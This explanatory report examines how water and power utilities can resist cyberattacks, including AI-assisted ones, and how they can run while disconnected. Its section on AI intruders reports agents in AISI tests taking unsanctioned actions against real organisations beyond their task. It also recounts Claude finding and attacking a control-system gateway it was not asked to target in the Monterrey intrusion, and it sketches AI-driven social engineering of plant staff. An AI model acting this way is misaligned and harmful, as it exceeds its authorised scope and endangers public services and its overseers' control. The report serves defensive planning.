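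Each of those controllers had a physical key switch that blocks new programs when it is set to "run", but staff had left it set to "program". The attackers' code then caused a fault, and the controllers shut the plant down safely, which led to the discovery. CISA now advises operators to put safety systems in their own zone. The key switch would have been a stronger barrier, since nobody can turn a key over a network. In a warning about a different make of controller, the FBI (2026) told operators to set the switch to "run". As with a diode, the drawback is that a remote update then needs a person at the machine.

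Volt Typhoon, a group that US agencies link to the Chinese state, has mostly stayed quiet after breaking into networks. The agencies said in 2024 that it had kept access to some victims' office networks for at least five years. At a small electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, it remained for more than 300 days in 2023. CISA explains that such intruders steal the passwords in a company's central staff directory. If the plant uses the same directory, those passwords also work on the plant's systems, and the intruder's login looks like a valid user's to a firewall. The remedy is a separate directory for OT, with no trust relationship between the two directories.

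Intruders who stay this long are probably preparing for sabotage in a future conflict. TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes* cites research by the security company Dragos, which found several groups mapping control loops and copying configuration files and alarm data. An intruder needs this knowledge to cause a particular physical effect. Because of this copying, an operator who finds an intruder has to assume that outsiders know the plant's settings, even after removing all of the intruder's software.

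In Poland, on 29 December 2025, attackers struck more than 30 wind and solar farms and a heat and power plant that serves almost half a million people. CERT Polska, the national incident-response team, found that they had entered the farms through boundary devices that combine a firewall with remote access, some of which did not require multi-factor authentication. The NCSC warns that boundary equipment is particularly open to attack if it has known flaws, and tells operators to update it routinely and replace it before it becomes obsolete.

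The outer boundary failed at both the farms and the heat and power plant. At the farms, the attackers damaged controllers and communication devices, and the grid operator lost contact with the sites, but they kept generating because generation didn't depend on that connection. At the heat and power plant, the computers behind the boundary had security software that blocked a program meant to erase their data, so the heat supply continued. At the Monterrey water utility, where attackers used AI models, the boundary in front of the operational systems apparently held.

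### Controllers with no boundary at all

The attacks on American controllers in 2026 needed less skill. On 7 April, six federal agencies announced that Iran-linked attackers were exploiting OT devices reachable from the internet. The targets were in water, energy and government services, and some victims suffered disruption and financial losses, according to Crowell & Moring's *CISA’s “CI Fortify” Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026). The agencies first warned about Rockwell Automation controllers, then on 22 July added Schneider Electric, Siemens and possibly other makes in an update to FBI and CISA's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026).

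Attackers whom US authorities linked to Iran had already exploited this weakness in 2023, when they shut down an Israeli-made controller at a pumping station in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. The Los Angeles Times article *States, Congress wrestle with cybersecurity after Iran hacks small-town water utilities* (2024) reports that an alarm alerted the crew, who switched to manual operation before customers noticed.

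A larger wave of attacks came within days of the July update. NPR's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front in the Iran war?* (2026) reports that a pump stopped at the treatment plant in Braham, Minnesota, a town of about 1,700 people. Residents used water from a storage tank for a couple of hours while workers took manual control of the pump. Maple Plain, Minnesota, briefly declared an emergency, and Clayton County, Georgia, told residents to boil their water after a pumping station failed. The FBI confirmed attacks in at least seven states, and CBS News' *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems* (2026) later put the number at 12 or more.

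According to a CISA alert, the attackers locked operators out of some controllers by changing the passwords and disconnected others by changing their network addresses. Neither step requires knowing how a waterworks treats its water. SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) reports that most of the controllers were plugged directly into a cellular modem. Paganini's *CISA Warns Water Utilities* (2026) notes that many had no firewall or gateway in between.

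Suppliers and contractors had installed some of these modems, and CISA warned that even utilities with mature security should check for them. A utility could have a well-designed buffer zone between its office and plant networks and still lose control of a pump through a modem that a contractor fitted for convenience. The FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency, which oversees American water utilities, told operators to take the controllers off the public internet and send remote access through a gateway.

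Officials suspected Iran, though President Trump publicly dismissed the idea. The homeland security secretary later wrote in testimony to Congress that Iranian government hackers had increasingly targeted water and other sectors since the war began in February. Hindustan Times' *Iran-linked cyberattacks have targeted US energy, water and financial systems* does not quote him blaming Iran for the July wave. For a waterworks choosing a barrier, the attackers' identity matters less than their method, because a gateway would have stopped anyone who relied on an open modem.

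Newsbomb, a Greek news site citing NBC News, reported that a cyberattack also put a British power station out of action for four days that July, with Iran again the suspect. Outsiders can't tell which boundary failed without a public account of how the attackers got in.

### Counting exposure and attacks

Security companies measure exposure by sending short requests to internet addresses and recording which devices answer in an industrial protocol. The scanning company Censys found about 145,000 exposed industrial services in 2024, roughly 48,000 of them in the United States. In 2026 it searched only for Rockwell controllers and found 5,219 worldwide, nearly 3,900 of them in the United States, according to infosecge's blog post *Iran Is Hitting Buttons in US Water Plants* (2026).

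The most widely quoted yearly count of attacks comes from Waterfall Security, an Israeli company. It counted 76 cyberattacks with physical effects worldwide in 2024 and, according to TechTarget, 57 in 2025. Its reports have covered deliberate, publicly known attacks that stopped or damaged physical operations in industry, transport and infrastructure.

| Source | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
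| Censys, 2024 | About 145,000 | Internet services worldwide that answer in an industrial protocol or show a control screen |
| Censys, 2026, relayed by infosecge | 5,219 | Rockwell controllers worldwide that answer from the internet |
| CISA, July 2026 | More than 100 | Internet-exposed US water systems that showed malicious activity |
| Waterfall, 2025 | 57 | Publicly known attacks worldwide with physical effects |

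Internet scans for exposed devices produce a good list of places to check, but the number of devices they find isn't the number of plants at risk. A device's reply doesn't prove that an attacker could stop a pump. Some of these devices are decoys set up by researchers, and a scan can't distinguish a town's water pump from a training bench at a college. Scans also miss controllers behind poorly defended office networks.

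Waterfall's number depends heavily on its counting rules. A company that stops production because criminals encrypted its office computers counts as having suffered a physical effect, even if nobody touched its controllers, as happened at Colonial Pipeline in 2021. Measuring how often attackers cross from office to plant would require removing these cases. The July wave adds one attack if a campaign counts once, but if each affected waterworks counts separately, that month alone might exceed the worldwide total for 2025.

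Waterfall Security also has a commercial interest, because it sells one-way gateways, which its *How to Apply the NCSC/CISA 2026 Guidance* advertises as "dramatically stronger than software". But the company reported fewer attacks for 2025 than for 2024, and a firm inventing figures to frighten customers would be unlikely to report a fall. The fall may mean little, because victims often don't disclose attacks, and some cases become public only years later.

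### What would give a failure rate

It would be useful to know how often each kind of barrier fails:

*failure rate = serious attempts that crossed the barrier ÷ all serious attempts on it*

Published cases reveal some of the successful break-ins through buffer zones but almost nothing about the total number of attempts. Ten known break-ins would be alarming out of 20 attempts but reassuring out of 20,000. Operators rarely publish failed attempts. Mundo Now's *Iran Cyberattack Attempts Target U.S. Energy and Telecom Systems* (2026) is an exception, relaying NBC's report of attacks on American energy and telecoms systems that apparently disrupted nothing. Even in that case, the public doesn't know how many attempts there were or what stopped them.

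The July attacks don't supply the missing number either. NPR counts more than 150,000 American water and wastewater systems, so a hundred targets would be fewer than one in a thousand. That fraction measures how often attackers chose a water system in one month. Most of the others may have had a good barrier or no internet connection, or the attackers' search may have missed them.

Operators would need to report, in confidence, each case in which an intruder had a working foothold on one side of a barrier and tried to cross it, along with the barrier's type and whether it held. Counting every blocked message instead wouldn't help, because a firewall blocks automated probes all day. An agency could publish totals from the operators' reports without naming anyone. The totals would still miss intruders whom nobody noticed, and those are more likely to be the ones who got across.

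Paid testers could avoid part of this problem. An agency could choose plants at random, give a skilled team the same foothold and the same number of days at each, and record which barriers the team crossed. If it tested 60 plants with diodes and the team crossed none, the true failure rate against that team would probably be below 5%. The same test on 60 plants with virtual networks would show how much more protection the more expensive diodes provide. The testers would have to stop short of the live controllers, or work on copies, because even a scan can knock an old PLC offline.

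CISA could start more cheaply by studying the July attacks. It could compare how controllers were connected at the hundred or so water systems that attackers targeted and at several hundred similar systems that they left alone. If nearly all the targets had open modems and few of the others did, utilities would have strong evidence for removing the modems first. The comparison wouldn't show how a gateway performs against a patient group such as Volt Typhoon, which doesn't need an open modem.

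## AI systems as intruders

Even if a waterworks refuses to install AI, AI systems that other people run can still reach it through any connection that leads to the internet. An attacker may direct the intrusion, or an AI system may stray into the waterworks' network from another task.

A waterworks needs the same barrier against a stray AI agent as against a model used by an attacker, but other people can do more about the stray agent. The company running it can block its route to the internet, watch what it does and switch it off. Nobody else can do that to a model that an attacker has downloaded and runs privately. Attackers also have reasons to choose a water system, such as ransom or sabotage, while a stray agent would probably end up there only if its task led it there.

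### Monterrey, January 2026

In January 2026 an unknown attacker broke into the office network of the water and drainage utility serving the Monterrey area of Mexico. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* reconstructs the attack from more than 350 files, mostly attack scripts written by AI. Gambit Security, another security company, recovered the files in late February and asked Dragos for help.

The attacker told Claude, Anthropic's model, to gather information across the office network. Claude planned much of the intrusion and wrote, tested and repaired the tools for it, including a 17,000-line main program. OpenAI's GPT models sorted the collected data and wrote it up in Spanish. The techniques were already public, but the work went much faster than usual. A program for controlling hijacked computers went from basic to professional in two days.

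During this search, Claude found a server with a gateway that passes data between the plant's control systems and the office. WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026) also notes that the attacker had not asked it to look for operational technology (OT). Claude recognised the product from its web interface and rated it a valuable target because control systems probably lay behind it. According to Dragos, this took hours after the attacker gained access to the office network, whereas a person would usually need considerably longer.

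The gateway required only a password. Claude studied the manufacturer's documentation, drew up lists of likely passwords and made many automated login attempts, all of which failed. Dragos found no further evidence that the attacker had breached the OT network. That finding rests largely on the attacker's files, which may be incomplete. But the attacker had scripts for almost everything, so the files would probably have included one for the pumps if the attacker had reached them.

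The rest of the campaign was far more successful. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* reports that, by Gambit's count, hackers broke into nine government agencies in two and a half months and stole data including 195 million identities and tax records. Dragos puts the number of government organisations at 11.

Dragos' download page, *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications*, advertises the company's monitoring software and says the need for detection inside OT networks "has never been more pressing". The Monterrey attack is weak evidence for this, because the attacker apparently never got inside the OT network. It better supports monitoring the office network and the gateway, where a flood of failed logins should be easy to spot. Dragos also says some things that go against its commercial interest, complaining of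 hype about AI attacks on infrastructure and saying that current models give attackers no new abilities against control equipment.

Dragos' more important argument is that far more criminals know how to attack office networks than know anything about OT. A data thief might once have ignored an industrial gateway because he didn't recognise it. An AI system can now explain what it is and suggest a way in. This argument seems right, and even a model of ordinary ability could do this if it had the information in the product manuals.

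### Practice networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests newer models by letting them attack simulated networks called cyber ranges. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 computers in four segments. A complete attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Another, "Cooling Tower", simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

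In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones, making it the first model to complete either range. The model failed on Cooling Tower, but it got stuck in the office part of that range, so the failure revealed little about its skill with control equipment. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version of the model had completed both ranges.

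| Model | Reported | The Last Ones completed | Average steps, of 32 | Cooling Tower completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 of 10 | 16 | No |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 22 | No |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | Not given | No |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | Not given | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 5, early version | July 2026 | 8 of 10 | Not given | Not given |
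| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 1 of 10 | 17 | Not given |

The Opus 5 result is second-hand. It comes from *It was in the system card*, a blog post by onyxdigital that quotes AISI's findings from Anthropic's documentation. The Kimi K3 result comes from an evaluation that CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, ran jointly with AISI (CAISI, 2026).

Ten attempts are too few to rank the models. A model that completes 3 of 10 could have a true success rate between about 7% and 65%. GPT-5.5 had completed 2 of 10 in an earlier report, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. But the overall change is clear, since at least five models had completed The Last Ones within about four months of the first.

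Kimi K3 matters despite its low score because its Chinese maker, Moonshot AI, planned to let anyone download it. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. Once a model has been downloaded, users can remove its safeguards, and its maker can't withdraw it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that the best downloadable models perform about as well as the leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. So a utility can't count for long on AI companies refusing to help attackers.

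The ranges are easier to attack than a well-defended plant. They have no defenders or security software, and a model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. The model also starts with access to the network, which a real attacker would have to gain first. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks, but says it can't be sure about well-defended ones. Many small water utilities are probably weakly defended too, judging by how many had controllers connected directly to a cellular modem in July 2026.

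CAISI adds that The Last Ones "contains an intentional attack path". Builders of a range always include a way through, but a plant with a good barrier may have none. A score of 8 out of 10 is therefore a poor guide to how often the same model would get through a real barrier.

*RangeFactory* (2026) tested leading AI agents on 1,148 practice networks, based on 287 attack chains, in which an attacker has to use each captured computer to reach the next segment. The agents were much better at the early break-ins than at continuing through several segments. This supports dividing networks into segments, though the agents may well improve.

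### Agents that exceeded their task

In 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's models broke into three companies. In a later incident at AISI, agents took unsanctioned action in 10 of 122 runs of one cybersecurity challenge, according to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried*. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that AISI counted 19 such actions against real people and organisations, and is not aware of any real-world harm. OpenAI confirmed that two involved its GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for the other 17.

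AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards, as was usual in such tests. It says there is no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, it has since promised to control internet access more strictly and to use monitoring that can block unauthorised actions. Anthropic now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against their developers' intentions as "low rather than very low", partly because of such incidents.

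These agents had instructions to break into computers, so they were more likely to attack an outside system than an agent that answers a utility's emails would be. But the specialists running the tests expected the models to attack something and still failed to contain them. A waterworks can't assume that every company running such agents will do better. In September, AISI reported that a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, took one serious kind of unsanctioned action more often in simulations than OpenAI's earlier models had.

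The Monterrey intrusion doesn't fit neatly into either category. A person directed it, but the model identified the control-system gateway without being asked to look for one. An attacker who wants only customer records could therefore interfere with a water supply and not realise it until a pump stopped.

### What changes at each barrier

An AI attacker can make many attempts cheaply. If each attempt has the same chance *p* of working, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts works is:

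*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

| Chance that one attempt works | After 20 attempts | After 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | Almost certain |
| 1% | 18% | Almost certain |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 10% |
| 0 (no path) | 0 | 0 |

AISI put the cost of a full-length attempt on one of its ranges at roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, and at $1.19 with the cheapest downloadable model it tested, which was less capable. Many criminals could afford twenty attempts at $85 each, a total of $1,700. But real attempts are rarely independent, because an early failure may set off an alarm and retrying the same wrong passwords achieves nothing.

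Exposed logins are most vulnerable to repeated guessing. A program that makes one guess a second can try 10,000 likely passwords in under three hours. If the login allows only five wrong guesses an hour, the same list takes 12 weeks. AI can improve the list, as Claude did by reading the maker's documentation, but the list still won't include a long random password.

**Unpatched gateways** are more vulnerable to faster attacks. Once a maker publishes a fix, attackers can study it to find the flaw, and a plant that waits for its next planned shutdown to install the fix stays exposed until then. ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University, gives models 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser and measures how far they can exploit each one. According to CAISI, the most capable models it compared with Kimi K3 gained full control using an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. OpenAI's *Path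 to Astra* reports a perfect score for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 more recent flaws. Astra also did well on that test, during which it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

A browser differs from an industrial gateway, and OpenAI was testing its own product. But if the skill carries over to gateways, plants will have less time to install each fix, and some attacks will use flaws that have no fix yet. If staff switch a gateway on only for repairs, it is exposed for only a few hours a month, whatever flaws it has.

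Segmenting a network adds steps at which an attack can fail. An agent with a 70% chance of crossing each of five boundaries has only a 17% chance of crossing all five in one run. However, an agent that fails at the fourth boundary may keep its access past the first three and retry only the fourth. Segmentation therefore mostly delays an intruder, which helps only if somebody notices the intruder and acts.

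The newest models may be improving faster at breaking in than at hiding, which offers some hope for detection. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the security company Irregular reports that the model scored 52% for evasion, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%, even though GPT-6 Astra was much better at finding and exploiting flaws.

**Diodes and air gaps** remove a path, so more attempts over that path make no difference. AI can still help an attacker prepare something to go around the barrier, such as a tampered supplier update that an engineer carries in. Building Stuxnet required detailed knowledge of unusual equipment, and AI may make such knowledge easier to get. An attacker could also put malware containing a small model on a USB drive, so that the malware could adapt inside the isolated network without outside instructions. The old computers in many plants would struggle to run such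 a model, which gives some protection for now.

**Staff** can let an intruder past any of these barriers. An AI system can't plug in a cable, but it can write to a technician as the pump supplier, answer questions convincingly for weeks and then ask the technician to fit a modem. If it approaches 200 employees and each has a 1% chance of complying, there is an 87% chance that at least one does. Training might halve that 1%, which still leaves a 63% chance. It works better to ensure that one person's mistake isn't enough to let an intruder in. For example, a plant can require two people to approve any new connection, and have them call the supplier on a number it already holds. People can also act as a barrier. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, human judgment rather than any automatic control stopped the most serious attempted action in AISI's incident.

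A robotaxi company is in a weaker position than a waterworks because it can't close every path into its systems while its cars are working. Its booking system has to accept requests from strangers, and the prank in San Francisco needed about 50 people only because each booked a car by hand. The company has to rely on limits, such as a cap on how many cars can head for one street.

### Whether established controls are enough

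Some of this evidence suggests that utilities need no new defences. After testing Mythos Preview, AISI advised installing updates, controlling access, configuring systems securely and keeping good logs, which security agencies have recommended for decades. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but did not succeed against "fully hardened targets". On this view, AI speeds up attacks that good defences already stop, so a utility should spend its money on passwords and firewalls before worrying about AI.

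OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) is less reassuring about the same model. It says that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many well-protected systems" without a person guiding each step. The two findings can both be true, because a well-protected system may still not be fully hardened, though most utilities probably don't meet even the lower standard.

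The Monterrey case partly supports the view that established controls are enough. The attacker used known techniques, and an ordinary control, a password that wasn't on the list, apparently kept the AI out of OT. Two other established controls would have made the attempt much harder. Guessing the password would not have been enough if the gateway had required a second proof of identity, and Claude might not have found the gateway at all if it had been in a buffer zone that ordinary office computers couldn't reach.

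But the utility had already lost control of part of its office network, and a single password protected the gateway. If staff had left the factory password in place, the attacker would probably have got in that day. The plant avoided a breach because one control held after others had failed or were missing, so its narrow escape does not show that other plants are safe.

The attack also took place three months before AISI reported that a model could complete The Last Ones. A newer model might have looked for a flaw in the gateway's software once the passwords failed. A good password wouldn't stop that, but removing the network path would. As models improve, removing network paths should therefore stay effective longer than controls that depend on flawless software.

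Established controls are probably still enough for a plant that has all of them and keeps them in working order. The July attacks on American water systems suggest that many plants don't. In the past, a small waterworks with poor security could hope that nobody who understood pumps would bother to attack it. AI makes that less likely, because an attacker no longer has to understand pumps and can attack many targets at once.

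Utilities can also use AI to test their own defences without installing any in the plant. AISI notes that defenders have reported significant advances in using recent models to find flaws. A utility, or an agency acting for many small ones, could set up a copy of its gateway on a network with no route to the internet or the plant, and let a model attack it. The utility could then fix each flaw the model found, or disconnect the affected equipment, before an attacker reached it. The 2026 incidents are a good reason to check first that the test network is isolated.

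## Running the service while disconnected

Cutting off a vulnerable gateway does a town little good if the water then stops. An operator can run disconnected if it can deliver a set amount of a service for a set time without receiving anything over outside networks. Both the amount and the time matter, because a waterworks that can supply its hospital for a month may not be able to supply the whole town for a week.

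A waterworks can keep running automatically after it unplugs its cable to head office. The PLC goes on dosing chlorine, and the operators still have their screens. Staff take over the exchanges that the connection used to automate, such as orders for chemicals. They have to run the pumps by hand only if the control computers fail or nobody trusts them any more. That could easily happen, because an intruder may have left a program inside before the disconnection.

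### What a waterworks would need

Staff are probably the hardest resource to find. Suppose a utility has 12 pumping stations that normally run unattended, and it loses its supervisory system. Staffing one station around the clock means covering 168 hours a week, which takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each. All 12 stations would need about 50 people, with no allowance for illness. A crew that drives between stations would need fewer people, but might take hours to reach a fault.

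The number of spare parts the works needs depends on what it is preparing for. If it has 40 PLCs and each fails about once in 20 years, it should expect an average of 0.5 failures in three months, and two spares would be enough about 99 times in 100. If an attacker corrupts all 40 at once, the works would need either 40 spares or a way to reload the old ones. The Australian Signals Directorate therefore wants operators to keep tested offline copies of the software and settings for every vital device, and to decide beforehand where to store the spares.

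Some industrial software won't start until it has checked its licence with a server elsewhere. POWER's *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals a Shift* (2026) calls such dependencies underappreciated, because a company may discover them only while restoring a system in a crisis. Disconnection plans also have to be on paper, because staff lose access to copies stored on the office network once they disconnect from it.

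### Three months, or weeks to months

The Australian Signals Directorate set the most demanding target in October 2025. It asked operators to be able to isolate their vital systems for three months while maintaining critical services, and to rebuild those systems completely and quickly if isolation fails. It defines critical services as those that sustain Australians' survival or support national security and economic stability, and accepts that other services may suffer in the short term.

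CISA followed in May 2026 with a programme also called CI Fortify. It asks operators to be able to run safely "for weeks to months", a vaguer target. According to Cybersecurity Dive, CISA tells them to assume that in a conflict the phones, the internet and their suppliers will be unreliable, and that attackers will already have some access to the control network. The programme isn't binding, but the law firm Crowell & Moring expects it to come up in insurance disputes and lawsuits after an incident.

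In both programmes, an operator first identifies the customers who can't go without, such as hospitals and military bases, and sets a target in megawatts or gallons a day. Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, told reporters that energy and transport companies can choose to serve one customer over another when capacity is short, but that water systems aren't designed that way. A waterworks would have to maintain pressure for everyone or ask the whole town to use less.

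The Directorate doesn't explain why it chose three months. Many plants would reach some limits sooner. A plant that stores 30 days of chlorine needs a delivery within a month, however good its network is, and cheap clocks drift too far for some equipment within days.

### Five stages of disconnection

On 28 July, CISA (2026) announced joint advice on isolating vital systems. The advice includes a staged plan for a fictional company that runs high-voltage power lines. The Australian Signals Directorate lists what the company disconnects at each stage but not what stops working as a result, so the two right-hand columns are inferences.

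| Stage | What the company disconnects | What probably stops | What staff do instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Remote workers' access to the control systems | Repairs and fault-finding from home | Drive to the site |
| 2 | Access from computers on the company's own premises | Changes made from an office desk | Work in the control room |
| 3 | Every link between the control systems and other networks | Data for billing and maintenance, cloud tools, software updates | Write down readings, carry files in on checked drives |
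| 4 | Less important links to other companies' control systems | Some live data from neighbouring grids | Telephone the neighbours |
| 5 | Everything else, including the regional system operator | Automatic exchange of readings and instructions | Follow agreed schedules, use a private radio |

Electricity can flow at every stage, since the plan cuts data links but leaves the power lines connected to the neighbouring grids. Substation equipment still cuts off a damaged line because it measures the current locally. The company loses its wider view of the grid, which matters most when a neighbour's power station fails and nobody can report it through the usual channel.

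A company could carry out the first two stages on a warning alone, since they cause little more than inconvenience. The third stage disrupts business and also removes most AI with access. Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption* (2026), an account of a SANS Institute survey, reports that 26% of the AI systems used in operations can write data or commands back to the controls, mostly through a cloud connection. Another 26% of respondents didn't know whether theirs could.

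When the connection to an AI system closes, the controller may keep the last target it received. If a cloud model had lowered a water plant's chlorine dose because the river was clean, and heavy rain muddied the river after the disconnection, the old target would be too low. Before cutting the link, staff need to enter a safe default for every value that an AI system sets.

The Directorate wants companies to decide in advance what triggers each stage. Otherwise they will be arguing about whether to stop the billing data while the intruder is at work. It also insists that a gradual plan must end in complete isolation, so a company can't prepare for only the two easy stages.

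### Three companies that had to do it

Ransomware and similar attacks have forced several large companies to disconnect with little preparation. The table covers three of the best-documented cases. The figures for Maersk and Norsk Hydro come mostly from the companies themselves.

| Company | What it disconnected | What continued | Duration | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maersk (shipping), 2017 | Its whole global network | Ships sailed, and staff handled about 80% of normal volume by hand | About ten days to rebuild the main systems | $250–300 million |
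| Norsk Hydro (aluminium), 2019 | Its plants from one another and from the company network | Smelters ran with more manual work; the division that shapes metal fell to about half its output | Most output back within weeks | About 650–800 million kroner ($75–90 million) |
| Colonial Pipeline (fuel), 2021 | Its control systems from infected office systems | Small parts of the pipeline, under manual control | More than five days stopped, then some days to recover | $4.4 million ransom, partly recovered; no agreed figure for the wider losses |

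NotPetya, a destructive program that spread through an update to Ukrainian accounting software, infected Maersk's network. Staff needed more than two hours to disconnect the global network, and by then the program had wiped most of it. The company kept about 150 copies of its central staff directory, but these constantly updated one another over the network, and the attack destroyed all but one. Maersk rebuilt its network from the surviving copy, in Ghana, which a power cut happened to have taken offline.

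Maersk's staff took bookings by telephone, private email and WhatsApp. The company's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, said in January 2018 that volume had dropped by only 20% while the company reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers. He was praising his own staff, and shipping tolerates a few days' delay better than most services. Seventeen of the group's 76 port terminals had serious trouble. One of them, a highly automated terminal in Rotterdam where driverless vehicles carry the containers, stood still for days.

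Norsk Hydro had a strong reason to keep its smelters running, because the metal in an aluminium smelter starts to freeze after some hours without power and can ruin the equipment. The company refused to pay a ransom, and workers switched production lines to manual control and printed orders on paper. According to the BBC, retired employees came back to some plants to show colleagues how to work the old way.

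Colonial had the worst result for the public, although the attackers encrypted only its office systems. They got in through an old remote-access account that needed only a password, according to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Threats to Critical Infrastructure* (2022), the record of a June 2021 hearing. Colonial quickly disconnected its control systems to protect them. In effect, it jumped to the third stage of the Australian plan, and the pipeline stopped. The pipeline ran for 5,500 miles and supplied about 45% of the East Coast's fuel. Drivers panic-bought petrol, and many service stations ran out.

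Colonial could disconnect but couldn't keep the pipeline running once it had. Shutting down was still defensible, because the company didn't yet know how far the intruders had got, and pumping fuel under pressure with controls that someone else might command could be far worse than a shortage. Colonial paid a ransom of 75 bitcoins, and the Department of Justice later recovered 63.7 of them.

The American pipeline regulator inspected Colonial's control rooms in 2020, before the attack. In 2022 it proposed penalties of $986,400, according to Pipeline & Gas Journal's *PHMSA Issues Proposed Civil Penalty to Colonial Pipeline Company*. Most of this, $846,300, was for an alleged failure to prepare for a manual shutdown and restart, MeriTalk reported. The regulator also proposed that Colonial test its plan for manual operation in every control room within 90 days of a final order.

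In *PHMSA Suggests Operators Should Be Prepared to Operate Sophisticated Pipelines Manually*, lawyers at Vinson & Elkins questioned whether a complex pipeline has to be capable of immediate manual operation, and warned that the penalty could discourage companies from shutting down when they should. The warning is reasonable, but the alleged fault was poor preparation, and better preparation would have made it easier to stop and restart safely.

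All three attacks were easier to survive than the crisis CISA has in mind. They mainly damaged office networks, they lasted days or weeks, and the phones worked. Maersk's staff also still had the internet, which they needed to take bookings over WhatsApp.

### Losing the skill

Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri asked Colonial's chief executive, Joseph Blount, whether the company could run its pipeline manually in a future attack. According to The Post Millennial (2021), Blount replied that it had run small parts that way, but that the workers who used to operate pipelines by hand had retired. Norsk Hydro could still call such workers back, but nobody can count on them being available in twenty years.

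Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial control rooms, argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that operators lose practice when automation takes over the routine work and leaves them to watch it. They then have to take control when something has gone wrong and the job demands more skill than usual. By this argument, more reliable automation leaves its operators worse prepared.

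Aviation has better measurements, because pilots can practise failures in a simulator. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a simulated Boeing 747 with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' hand-flying was a little rusty but mostly sound, even among those who rarely practised it. They had much more trouble keeping track of their position without the map display, deciding what to do next and recognising a failed instrument.

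If the same holds in a waterworks, staff will remember how to turn a valve but may not know which valve to turn, or by how much, without a screen that shows the whole system. A drill in which staff only turn valves would miss this. However, sixteen pilots is a small sample, and their work differs from plant control. Pilots also get regular simulator sessions, which few waterworks could offer.

The 2009 crash of Air France flight 447 shows how quickly people can get into trouble when they have to take over from automation. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew stalled an aircraft that could still fly. All 228 people aboard died. French investigators noted that the pilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed. Confusing alarms also contributed, so lost skill doesn't fully explain the crash.

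Plants also depend on a few people. Help Net Security's *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (2026) reports that 68% of respondents to the main SANS survey of 2026 said losing one or two veteran employees would delay their response to an incident or create severe risk. A third of organisations are using AI or automation to cope with staff shortages, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (2026). The most common investment, at 42%, is in detecting threats and anomalies in real time, which shouldn't make anyone worse at running a pump, although AI that decides how to run the pump is more likely to.

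### Exercises and costs

SANS asked 696 practitioners whether their critical processes could sustain safe production in manual mode, without central control, for more than 48 hours. Only 15% said yes, while 34% said partly and 40% didn't know. Australia's target is about 90 days.

Every security chief who answered the leadership part of the survey expected the plant to keep running if attackers took over the office network. Some of the gap between leaders and practitioners comes from the questions, because practitioners had to imagine losing their supervisory system, which an isolated plant would normally keep. The 15% therefore probably understates how many could run disconnected. The leadership sample was also small. Still, it is bad enough that 40% of practitioners didn't know, and only 14% of the leaders reported routine technical tests.

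Of the companies that test their plans at least once a year and treat cyberattacks as part of their general emergency planning, 46% said they could bring their most important site back within a day, compared with 27% of all respondents. These are the companies' own estimates, and companies that test every year probably also have more money and better equipment. Many exercises also leave out the people who run the plant. Leaders said they require office security staff in 83% of their discussion exercises, but plant managers, engineers and operators in only 58%.

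No agency appears to have published the results of an isolation exercise under CI Fortify. In September 2026, CISA officials said that they and their allies were still assessing organisations' ability to isolate and recover, and would publish the lessons later, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Preps CI Fortify Recovery Guidance, Urges Testing*. Matthew Rogers, a control-systems specialist at CISA, warned that short tests of separate parts can make a plan look sound when it isn't. MeriTalk's *CISA Readies CI Fortify Cyber Recovery Exercises* reported that a programme of discussion exercises had not started by mid-October. Layoffs and departures have also reduced staff at the regional offices that are supposed to help with the assessments.

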